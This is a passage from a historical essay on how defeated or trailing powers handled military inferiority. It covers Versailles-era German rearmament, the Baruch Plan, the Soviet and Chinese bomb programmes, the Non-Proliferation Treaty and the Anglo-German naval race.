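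Public opinion was also more of an obstacle in Japan, as Low's account of the Tanashi dispute shows. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. That summer the people of Tanashi, in western Tokyo, learned that an institute for nuclear physics would be built nearby. The town council voted 11 to 10 against it, because the government had promised not to remilitarise and had then strengthened its armed forces. The physicist Sin-itirō Tomonaga later met more than a hundred residents to assure them that the work was pure research. The institute opened anyway in 1955, but given this much opposition to a civilian laboratory, it is hard to imagine a government building a bomb factory without a crisis.

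Many West Germans opposed nuclear weapons too, partly because a war fought with them would have destroyed their own country. Their government sought a share in nuclear weapons despite opinion polls and protests, and stopped because of American pressure.

The explanations probably differ in importance between the two countries. In West Germany, the evidence favours American protection combined with American pressure. In Japan, protection worked alongside public opinion that would have made any other policy very damaging politically. One test is what happens when the guarantee looks weaker. In *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*, Payne (2026) asks why German nuclear weapons are "on the table" again and looks for the answer in the Russian threat and the reliability of the American commitment. If doubts about protection can revive the question after more than 70 years, the renunciation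 was always conditional.

### What they regained, and what they did not

Both countries recovered their position in civilian technology. West Germany became a leader in cars, chemicals and machine tools. By the late 1960s Japan had the second-largest market economy in the world, and in the 1980s it led the world in memory chips, which brought it into a trade conflict with the United States. A state can therefore give up the most powerful weapon of its time and still be among the leaders in most of the technologies that make people rich.

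Aviation is the exception. Before 1945 both countries built some of the world's best military aircraft. The bans lasted seven years in Japan and about ten in West Germany, just as jet engines were replacing propellers, and neither country has since produced a large jet airliner by itself. West German companies returned to the industry mainly through European projects such as Airbus. The bans are not the only reason, since Britain faced no ban and also struggled to compete with American manufacturers. But a state that leaves a field while its technology is changing may have to spend much more to return, even if nobody blocks it.

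Japan also kept the means to build a bomb. It owns about 44 tonnes of plutonium separated from used reactor fuel, around four-fifths of it stored in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the plutonium stored in Japan alone would be enough for about a thousand. Japan makes large solid-fuel rockets, which resemble long-range missiles. International inspectors monitor the plutonium and have never found Japan diverting any of it to weapons.

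This arrangement has suited Japan well. It limited what Japan did with its nuclear knowledge but let Japan keep it, which left the option of building weapons if the American guarantee failed. Having that option makes restraint easier to accept, but it also gives neighbours a reason to remain suspicious. A rival that demanded that Japan dismantle every reactor and laboratory would have asked for far more than the United States did.

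### Germany after 1918

Germany accepted detailed limits on its armed forces in the Treaty of Versailles of June 1919. It had lost the war but kept its government and most of its industry. Allied troops occupied the Rhineland, in the west, but not Berlin. The limits were stricter in most respects than those West Germany accepted in 1954, and German officers evaded nearly all of them.

| | Treaty limit | Evasion |
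|---|---|---|
| Army | 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers; no conscription or general staff | Trained its small force to lead a larger one, and kept a general staff under another name |
| Navy | 15,000 men, six battleships and no submarines | Designed submarines through a company in the Netherlands |
| Air force | None | Trained airmen at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from 1925 |
| Tanks | None | Tested tanks and trained crews near Kazan in the Soviet Union |
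| Poison gas | None | Ran tests with Soviet help at a site on the Volga |

An Allied commission spent years in Germany supervising the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles. But the inspectors depended on German officials, who often obstructed them, and they had no access to the Soviet Union, where Germany did its most advanced weapons work. Both countries were outcasts after the war, and the Soviet government gave the German army bases in exchange for technical knowledge. The inspectors left Germany for good in January 1927.

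The treaty also did not mention long-range rockets, which hardly existed in 1919. Any list of banned weapons has this problem with weapons developed later. The omission was one reason the German army took an interest in rockets, and in 1932 it hired the young engineer Wernher von Braun. By 1944 his rockets were hitting London. The Allies learned from this, and in 1946 they banned fields of research such as rocket propulsion as well as finished weapons.

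Most German scientists and engineers were patriotic and felt humiliated by the defeat of 1918, according to Mick. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted military research, money was short and many of them had no job. The limits therefore gave skilled people a personal reason to want them gone. When Hitler's government offered enormous sums for weapons research, they needed little prompting to work for it. After 1945, by contrast, many German researchers could find respectable work in industry or abroad.

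In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force, reintroduced conscription and set a target of 36 army divisions. Britain, France and Italy condemned these breaches of the Treaty of Versailles but did nothing more. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35% as large as its own. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, which the treaty had made a demilitarised zone, and again nobody stopped them.

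The Allies were stronger than Germany for most of this period and could have enforced the limits, but they disagreed about what the limits were for. France wanted to keep Germany weak, while many people in Britain came to see the treaty as unfair. In 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to collect unpaid reparations. The operation was expensive, Britain disapproved, and France was reluctant to act alone again. Limits on a defeated state last only as long as the winners are willing to enforce them, and that willingness tends to fade with time.

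### The Phoenix factor

The economic effects of defeat also tend to fade. In *The Costs of Major Wars* (1977), the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler compared winners, losers and neutral countries from the two world wars. They projected each country's pre-war growth forward and measured how far its actual output fell short. The wars made little lasting difference to the winners and the neutrals. The losers fell far behind at first, but then grew fast enough to return to their pre-war trend within 15 to 20 years, and some overtook the winners. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the "Phoenix factor".

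The German dates fit this pattern. Hitler announced open rearmament a little over 16 years after the armistice of 1918, and 16 years after Germany's defeat in 1945, West Germany was prosperous and still interested in nuclear weapons. If the pattern is general, the winner of a war has less than a generation to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting settlement.

This pattern of recovery may not be general, because the sample covers only two wars and consists mainly of industrialised countries, several of which appear in both. Later researchers have also struggled to explain the recovery. The economist Mancur Olson suggested that defeat sweeps away cartels, lobbies and other groups that hold an economy back. Kugler and Arbetman (1989), in *Exploring the “Phoenix Factor” with the Collective Goods Perspective*, tested that idea by asking whether the destruction of a country's political and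 economic order accounts for its recovery within two decades. Foreign aid is not an obvious explanation either, since Britain and France each received more from the Marshall Plan than West Germany did.

*Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013), a follow-up study, looked at the most severe international and civil wars since 1920. Populations always recovered, but economies recovered less reliably, and the phoenix-like rebound occurred in the most developed countries. That makes sense if recovery depends on skills and institutions that survive the bombing. The Phoenix factor is therefore more relevant to a rich, educated rival than to a poor one.

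*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026), which uses data on 60 countries over 150 years, estimates that an average war cuts output by close to 10% in the country where it is fought, and that the damage can spread to that country's trading partners. Germany fought the First World War mostly on other countries' land, while the Second left its own cities in ruins. Its two recoveries therefore began from very different levels of destruction, a difference that is missed if they are compared only as defeats.

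The Phoenix factor also concerns what a country can do rather than what it chooses to do. West Germany's and Japan's output recovered much as Organski and Kugler would predict. This gave them the wealth to compete for military leadership again, but they did not try.

### Defeat with and without occupation and guarantees

Defeat alone did not make Germany give up military competition after 1918. It forced the country to hide its efforts for about 16 years while it waited for the winners to lose interest. Adding a guarantee did not end the competition either. Under the Locarno treaties of 1925, Britain and Italy guaranteed Germany's western border, which protected Germany from another invasion like that of the Ruhr, but the German army opened its flying school at Lipetsk in the same year. Locarno did not protect Germany's eastern border, however, and no ally offered to defend the country so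 that it could do without a large army.

After 1945 the winners did much more. They occupied both defeated countries completely and took supreme authority over them, replacing the central government in Germany and ruling through the existing one in Japan. They helped write or approved new constitutions, then stayed on as protectors. The two countries' restraint outlasted the research bans by decades, so the bans alone cannot explain it. But the occupation also left behind troops, political parties and laws that made the guarantee of protection work, so we cannot know how well a guarantee would have worked without them.

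The Cold War also mattered, because West Germany and Japan accepted American protection out of fear of the Soviet Union, and the United States helped them recover for the same reason. Weimar Germany had no such reason to rely on its former enemies, and it worked with Moscow, which shared its grievances, to rearm. Without the Soviet threat, the occupations might have ended sooner and the old rivalries might have returned. The three cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

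West Germany and Japan show that a guarantee is easier to accept when it comes from a state that is no longer the main threat. By the time West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, it had a functioning government, a strong economy and a real choice. Signing was the closest either country came to a voluntary concession in its early postwar history, but West Germany yielded to pressure from the United States, the ally defending it, rather than to the Soviet Union, the rival it feared.

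## Nuclear inferiority: who gave way and who built a bomb

The Soviet Union faced a harder choice than West Germany did. From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and Moscow had to decide how to respond to a hostile rival that could destroy its cities. This is the closest precedent for a trailing state facing the sole holder of a decisive technology. Washington offered to give up its monopoly by agreement, but Moscow refused.

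### The American offer

In March 1946 a panel of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for the State Department. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, refinery and reactor that could contribute to a bomb. National governments could run only safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. The report argues that inspection alone would fail if rival governments ran the dangerous plants, because inspectors would struggle to tell whether a legal mine was diverting uranium to a bomb factory. If all national mining were illegal, inspectors could treat the existence of any national mine as a warning.

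The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed, no single state would have them all, whether or not states kept their promises.

The order of the steps was much less balanced. The consultants accepted that the monopoly would end within five to 20 years anyway, and proposed that the United States give it up in stages. Control of raw materials would come first, and negotiators would decide later when the United States had to give up its bombs. The report also assured Americans that they would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down midway, and Soviet officials could read this assurance because the report soon became public.

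President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a very different proposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous work | The Authority, including all uranium mining | The Authority, but private companies can mine and refine | National governments |
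| What Moscow reveals early on | Its uranium and thorium deposits | The same | Nothing until a ban is in force |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | Once controls are working and punishments are fixed | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment for cheating | Not specified | Swift and certain, with no veto in the Security Council | Under each country's own laws, with the veto intact |

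Baruch understood the commitment problem, at least from the American side. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union needed reassurance too, but the plan gave it very little. For years the Soviets would have had to accept foreign inspectors and go without a bomb, while the United States kept its bombs and the factories that made them.

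Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected to this, saying that Moscow held only "two cards": American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Baruch wanted Moscow to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. *International Control of Powerful Technology* describes this as a hidden American veto, since Washington could pull out midway, having learned a great deal and given up little.

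Baruch's objection to the formal veto mattered less. The only serious penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and a Security Council veto could not stop the other powers from declaring it. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

### Why Moscow refused

Gromyko's proposal had the same fault in reverse, because it asked the United States to disarm before anyone had agreed how to detect cheating. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called it "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the real issue, inspection (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the Soviets knew the Americans would refuse.

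The Soviet Union had good reasons to fear inspectors. Inspectors could have found targets for American bombers, and their presence would have threatened a government that relied on secrecy. Most members of the United Nations sided with Washington, and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be "in reality, probably… American".

In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn also warned his superiors that opposing all verification made the Soviet position look weak. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's own files, Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a call for inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet officials were less flexible in private. The Department of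 Energy's *Negotiating International Control* quotes a Soviet diplomat telling one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies in complete freedom".

According to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the UN's atomic commission adopted Baruch's recommendations on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

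Fairer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Although this is a late recollection, it is consistent with Stalin's order for a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal would have needed very different circumstances, such as a Soviet leadership content to be a junior partner, or two sides of roughly equal strength.

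### Catching up in four years

Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, his security chief, in charge of the programme, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov led the science. Spies helped enormously. Klaus Fuchs, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, Soviet safes held about 10,000 pages of mostly American reports, which Kurchatov used to check his own team's results. The Americans also published an official history of their project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

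Even with stolen papers, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build factories. It mined uranium in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia and used prisoners as construction workers. Its first experimental reactor started in December 1946, and a reactor to make plutonium followed in June 1948. On 29 August 1949 it tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe cite an estimate that the programme cost more than the Manhattan Project. Stalin did not concede, even though the country was poor, had just lost around 27 million people in the war, and suffered a famine in 1946 and 1947.

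Two American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, predicted in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years. General Groves expected a Soviet bomb to take one or two decades because he thought Soviet industry was hopelessly backward and the country lacked good uranium. Weeks before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

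### Why the monopoly brought so little

The American arsenal was tiny for most of this period. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists two weapons in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the bombs were hard to assemble and deliver, and planners did not know where many of the targets were. The United States was also cutting its conventional forces. *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) describes a planned military budget that fell from $70 billion to $49 billion in 1946, with a further cut to $15 billion to follow.

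The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, examined an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that such an attack would have destroyed 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but might have made the population more determined to fight.

Many people wanted to attack anyway. Generals such as Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. The military analyst George Eliot came closest to a plan for forcing a concession. In a 1949 book, he proposed bombing Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

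Government officials also considered the idea. In December 1947 a board reviewing the atomic tests at Bikini urged the United States to revise its definition of aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs marked these passages for Truman's attention. He did not adopt the policy, and later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In April 1950 NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, considered preventive war and rejected it. That summer General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, publicly recommended attacking the Soviet Union, and the head of the air force removed him.

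In Fearon's terms, the United States was the declining state and had the usual motive for preventive war. But the public was tired of fighting, an attack might have failed, and many officials thought the Soviet Union was years away from a bomb. Their overconfidence probably made war less likely. It also made them less willing to offer Moscow better terms while they still had something to trade.

The bomb did not get the United States a political settlement either. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, initially treated it as leverage over the Soviets, but by late 1945 he had found that it was not helping. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 even though only the United States had atomic weapons, and Truman supplied the city by air. According to CrimeReads, Army Secretary Kenneth Royall pointed out that the government had no official policy on when it would use the bomb. The monopoly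 may have deterred a Soviet invasion of western Europe, if Stalin ever considered one, but it did not make him give up territory or end his bomb program.

The Soviet Union survived coming second to the bomb. Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* observes that being first would have mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming second mattered in the Cold War. The Soviet Union did give way in 1962, when the United States had roughly eight times as many warheads. Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in return for a public promise not to invade the island and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The United States kept both promises during the Cold War. But Moscow gave way only in that crisis, and then built up its arsenal until it matched the American one. It accepted ceilings on missile launchers in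 1972, after it had caught up.

### China builds a bomb despite two superpowers

China was much poorer than the Soviet Union and eventually had both nuclear superpowers as adversaries. Mao Zedong's government decided to build a bomb in January 1955. During the Korean War, American officials had hinted that they might use nuclear weapons, and they openly threatened to do so two months after Mao's decision, in a dispute over islands held by Taiwan. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb, but it broke that promise in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960. China continued the program alone through a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

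American records show how seriously Washington considered stopping it:

- **July 1963:** President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested.
- **April 1964:** A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack.
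- **15 September 1964:** A memorandum by McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, records that President Johnson and his advisers would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They agreed to approach Moscow about joint action, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest.

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. In March 1969, its troops fought those of its former ally, the Soviet Union, on their shared border. On 18 August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites, according to the American record of the conversation. China took the danger seriously enough to move leaders out of Beijing, and it agreed to border talks but kept its nuclear weapons.

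Neither superpower wanted to bear the consequences of a war with China, and they never agreed to fight one together. China's weakness may have protected it, since a poor country with a few bombs seemed tolerable to them.

Once China had a deterrent, it accepted great inferiority in numbers. For half a century it kept at most a few hundred warheads while the superpowers built tens of thousands, and it began a rapid expansion only recently, reaching about 600 by 2025. This resembles following at a distance, because China insisted on having the weapon but not on matching its rivals' arsenals.

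### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most countries never built a bomb, and since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has made that restraint a legal commitment. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian material stays in civilian use. In exchange, members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

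The nuclear powers have not kept their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty very well. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no replacement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not oblige anyone to defend a member that is attacked.

Many of the roughly 190 states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no realistic prospect of a bomb and gave up little. For others, the main benefit was that their neighbours gave up the bomb too. A country that would want nuclear weapons only if its neighbour had them is better off if both can prove they have none. Argentina and Brazil did something similar in 1991. After both had returned to civilian rule, they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Both later joined the treaty, and neither had to concede from a position of weakness.

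The treaty also lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. This makes signing less frightening, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

### Four states that gave something up

South Africa, Ukraine, Libya and Iraq gave up weapons or programmes they already had, under very different conditions.

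| | What it gave up | What it received | How others checked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six complete bombs | No formal bargain, but an end to isolation | IAEA inspections and production records | Peaceful transfer of power in 1994 |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 strategic warheads, plus missiles and bombers | Reactor fuel, debt relief, money for dismantling and assurances about its borders | Ukrainian observers in Russia and American-funded dismantling | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022 |
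| Libya | Centrifuges, uranium and a bomb design, as well as chemical weapons | An end to American sanctions and restored diplomatic relations | American, British and international inspectors | NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 |
| Iraq | A secret nuclear programme, chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles | A ceasefire and the prospect of an end to sanctions | UN inspections from 1991 to 1998 and from 2002 to 2003 | American-led invasion in 2003 |

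South Africa disarmed as the danger that had justified its bombs was fading. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in the region. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling as white minority rule neared its end, and some observers suspect that he did not want a Black majority government to inherit the bombs. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 but admitted only in 1993 that it had built weapons. Inspectors then compared its records with the remaining material. South Africa kept roughly 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which it could use to make more bombs.

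Ukraine inherited its nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and the warheads needed maintenance that Ukraine could not easily provide. Ukraine was also a poor new country that would have lost Western help if it had kept them. In Budapest in December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders. American negotiators chose the word "assurances" because they would not guarantee to fight for Ukraine. The signatories agreed to consult one another, and to appeal to the Security Council if someone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Russia has a veto there, so it could block the council from acting against its own invasion. Baruch's worry about the veto was more reasonable here, because the smaller country could not simply resort to war.

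Libya had much less to lose. It had bought equipment from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network but was still years from a bomb. Secret talks with Britain and the United States began in March 2003, the month the two countries invaded Iraq. Gaddafi announced that December that Libya would give up its weapons program, after they had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts. But he had wanted relief from sanctions for years, so fear of invasion is only part of the explanation. His relations with the West were better for more than seven years. The 2011 war began with an uprising, not a dispute over weapons, although the NATO countries might have hesitated to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya.

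Iraq shows that coercion can both fail and succeed against the same government. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded with a larger secret programme. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with far more intrusive powers dismantled that programme. But Iraq had also destroyed many weapons secretly, without records that would satisfy the inspectors, and Saddam wanted Iran to remain unsure what he still had. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Saddam also had little incentive to prove his innocence, because official American policy since 1998 had been to seek his removal whatever the inspectors found.

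### Iran's reversible concession

Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and let inspectors verify the limits, but it did not abandon the programme. Under a July 2015 agreement with the United States, China, Russia and three European powers, it shipped out most of its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and capped enrichment at 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. In return, it got relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but in May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored its sanctions.

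Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. On 13 June 2025, two days before another planned round of talks between Iran and Washington, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders. American bombers joined the attack on 22 June. Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further, and inspectors could no longer verify where it was. UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

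The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after talks in Geneva, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire in April did not settle the nuclear dispute. Anyone making a later offer has to persuade a government that has seen one agreement abandoned and two rounds of talks end in bombing.

Iran had done enough to alarm its enemies but had no weapon to deter them, a danger it would have avoided by either disarming or building a bomb. North Korea did build one, and the United States has never attacked its nuclear sites. This gives Iran's hardliners a strong argument for a bomb, though trying to build one now could bring another attack before Iran succeeded.

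### Does weakness explain who yields?

No great power able to make nuclear weapons has renounced them simply because a rival built them first. The Soviet Union and China could catch up, and both refused to stop. Britain and France also built bombs, even though they had American protection. West Germany and Japan are the closest to exceptions, but they had been defeated and occupied before the United States, by then their ally, helped keep them non-nuclear.

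The other half of the pattern is less reliable. Pakistan and North Korea were much weaker than their main enemies and built bombs at enormous cost. Israel did so as a small, new state. But South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes under American pressure because they depended on the United States for defence. As in West Germany, dependence on a protector seems to have mattered more than weakness. Changes of government also helped end weapons programmes in South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, by bringing in leaders who had less use for a bomb or feared their neighbours less.

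Ukraine is the most troubling case because it gave its weapons to the country it had most reason to fear. The other states mostly yielded to an ally, an outside power or their own changed circumstances. Their cases offer little evidence that a capable great power would disarm because its main rival promised restraint.

### How Libya and Ukraine changed later offers

In March 2011, within days of the first NATO air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security to disarm Libya before attacking it. When John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, held up Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament in 2018, North Korea objected furiously. American officials meant the quick removal of equipment in 2004, but North Koreans thought of Gaddafi's death.

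Khamenei also mocked Gaddafi in 2011 for handing over his nuclear equipment, yet Iran signed its own deal four years later, so Libya's fate did not make agreement impossible. Iran did, however, keep its centrifuge technology and trained scientists, and it insisted on a deal it could reverse. That caution looked sensible after the United States withdrew in 2018, because Iran could resume enrichment even though it had no way to make Washington restore the agreement.

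Ukraine's experience mainly made written assurances less credible. Since 2022 its government has sought NATO membership, weapons and foreign troops, and has dismissed another Budapest Memorandum as worthless. A state considering a similar bargain can reasonably ask who would fight for it, and how much of what it gave up it could rebuild if nobody did.

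## Naval races that ended in concession: Germany, Britain and Japan

The battleship races of the early twentieth century are a better test of whether a great power will accept second place than the cases of Iraq, Libya and Ukraine, which were far weaker than the powers they dealt with. Three great powers gave way in these races without first suffering a military defeat. Germany stopped trying to rival the British navy in 1913. In a 1922 treaty, Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and Britain gave up its claim to the world's largest navy.

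### The Dreadnought and the German fleet laws

In 1898 and 1900 the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed laws to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval office, wanted two German capital ships (battleships and the faster but more lightly armoured battle cruisers) for every three British ones. His office acknowledged in a 1900 memo, *The "Risk Fleet"* (German History in Documents and Images), that Germany could not attack British trade because Britain had too many ships and overseas bases. The fleet only had to be strong enough for Britain to fear fighting it. According to Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Tirpitz hoped this would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power.

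In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and used steam turbines to reach 21 knots. It made every older battleship second-rate, including Britain's own, so Germany could compete in the new type from a nearly equal start. In 1906 the Reichstag voted for three large ships a year, and in 1908 it raised this to four.

Until then Britain had worried more about France and Russia. In 1909 rumours that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding caused a public panic. Prasad and Welch recount Churchill's joke that the navy had asked for six new ships, the economists had offered four, and the government had compromised on eight. Maurer (2014) counts 29 British capital ships launched between 1908 and 1912, against 17 German ones. Germany's naval budget almost doubled in those years, while Britain's rose by just over 40%.

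Britain also found it easier to raise the money. Its government pushed new taxes through in the "People's Budget" of 1909, though this caused a constitutional crisis. In the same year, the German government proposed an inheritance tax to help pay for the fleet, and the Reichstag rejected it. Skold (2023) explains in *The Race with No Finish Line* that the tax threatened the landowners who traditionally supported the Kaiser.

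### The Haldane mission and the 16 to 10 ratio

In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to look for a deal. Britain wanted Germany to build fewer ships, while Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which would have undermined Britain's understanding with France. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted better relations, but Tirpitz could block any agreement that touched the fleet. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because neither side would sign anything to its disadvantage. That spring the Reichstag authorised three more capital ships.

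Churchill, who had become navy minister the previous autumn, tried to convince Germany that it could not win. In March 1912 he announced that Britain would keep 60% more modern capital ships than Germany and would build two for every one that Germany added to its programme. He told a newspaper editor that Britain would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". He also offered a "naval holiday" in which Britain would skip five ships if Germany skipped the three it planned for 1913.

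In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that a ratio of 16 British ships to 10 German ones would be acceptable for the next few years, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Limiting the Fleets*. Four days later a member of the British parliament asked whether the two countries could now cut their existing fleets in the same proportion. UK Parliament's *Great Britain and Germany* records that the government replied cautiously, welcoming the friendly tone of the German discussions and putting off everything else until the next naval budget.

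Tirpitz conceded little by accepting a ratio of 10 German capital ships to 16 British. This was 62.5% of British strength, and his original target had been 67%. He could not reach even the lower limit. By the outbreak of war in 1914, Britain had 45 modern capital ships in service or under construction, which would have allowed Germany 28, but Germany had 26, or 58%.

Germany had settled for following Britain at a distance, but its rulers would not agree to a formal cap on their fleet. In 1913 Churchill twice repeated his offer of a naval holiday, a pause in building battleships. In February 1914 Tirpitz told the Reichstag that Germany would refuse even a formal proposal. A holiday might have encouraged the fleet's opponents in the Reichstag and put shipyard workers out of work. The Kaiser took the idea as an insult and boasted of having shown the English that "when they touch our armaments,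 they bite on granite".

### Money, the army and the British response

One of the reasons historians give for why Germany fell back is that Britain outbuilt it. Bönker writes that clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost at once that Germany had lost, although German naval leaders struggled to admit it.

Money also constrained Germany's naval expansion. The German treasury fought the navy's demands, and its head, Adolf Wermuth, resigned in 1912 rather than accept another increase. Tirpitz had expected Britain to be unable to crew more ships by about 1918 or 1919, because it paid volunteer sailors while Germany used conscripts. But his own funds ran out sooner, and by 1914 he was telling the Kaiser that the Reichstag would not pay for another expansion.

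A third explanation is that Germany needed to put its army first. It had France on one side and Russia on the other, and a fleet could not defend it against either. According to *The Origins of German Seapower* (Weir, 1982), the Reichstag went back to giving the army priority in the budget in 1912, the year before Tirpitz accepted the ratio. Skold adds that the army always had first claim on defence money.

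The army's needs best explain when Germany conceded. Germany was already short of money in 1909, yet it passed another navy law in 1912. In 1913 the Reichstag approved a huge expansion of the army and a special levy on wealth to pay for it, so Germany could still raise money when it took a danger seriously enough. British shipbuilding made the fleet look like a poor investment, and the army looked like a better one. A state may therefore concede one race because it is more worried about another.

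Some Germans wanted their own government to lose the naval race. August Bebel, the leader of the Social Democrats, repeatedly urged the British Foreign Office to keep building warships. He feared that if Britain looked weak, the Kaiser might lead Germany into a war.

### War despite the concession

Relations improved for a while. Britain and Germany worked together to keep the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913 from spreading, and British battleships visited the German port of Kiel for its annual regatta in June 1914, less than six weeks before the two countries went to war.

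According to Bönker, losing the naval race made war more likely, though the race did not cause the decision for war. The loss added to a panic among the German elite that their country was losing its place as a world power, and Bönker thinks Germany would not have taken the risks it did in July 1914 without this panic. Conceding the race also did nothing about the Russian army, whose growth frightened German leaders more than the British navy did. A state that wins one part of a rivalry may face a more desperate opponent in the rest of it.

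### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the winners began a new naval race. The United States was building a "Navy Second to None". According to *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022), Japan planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight cruisers, all less than eight years old. To keep 16 ships that new, Japan would have had to build two a year indefinitely, and by 1921 the navy already took almost a third of the national budget.

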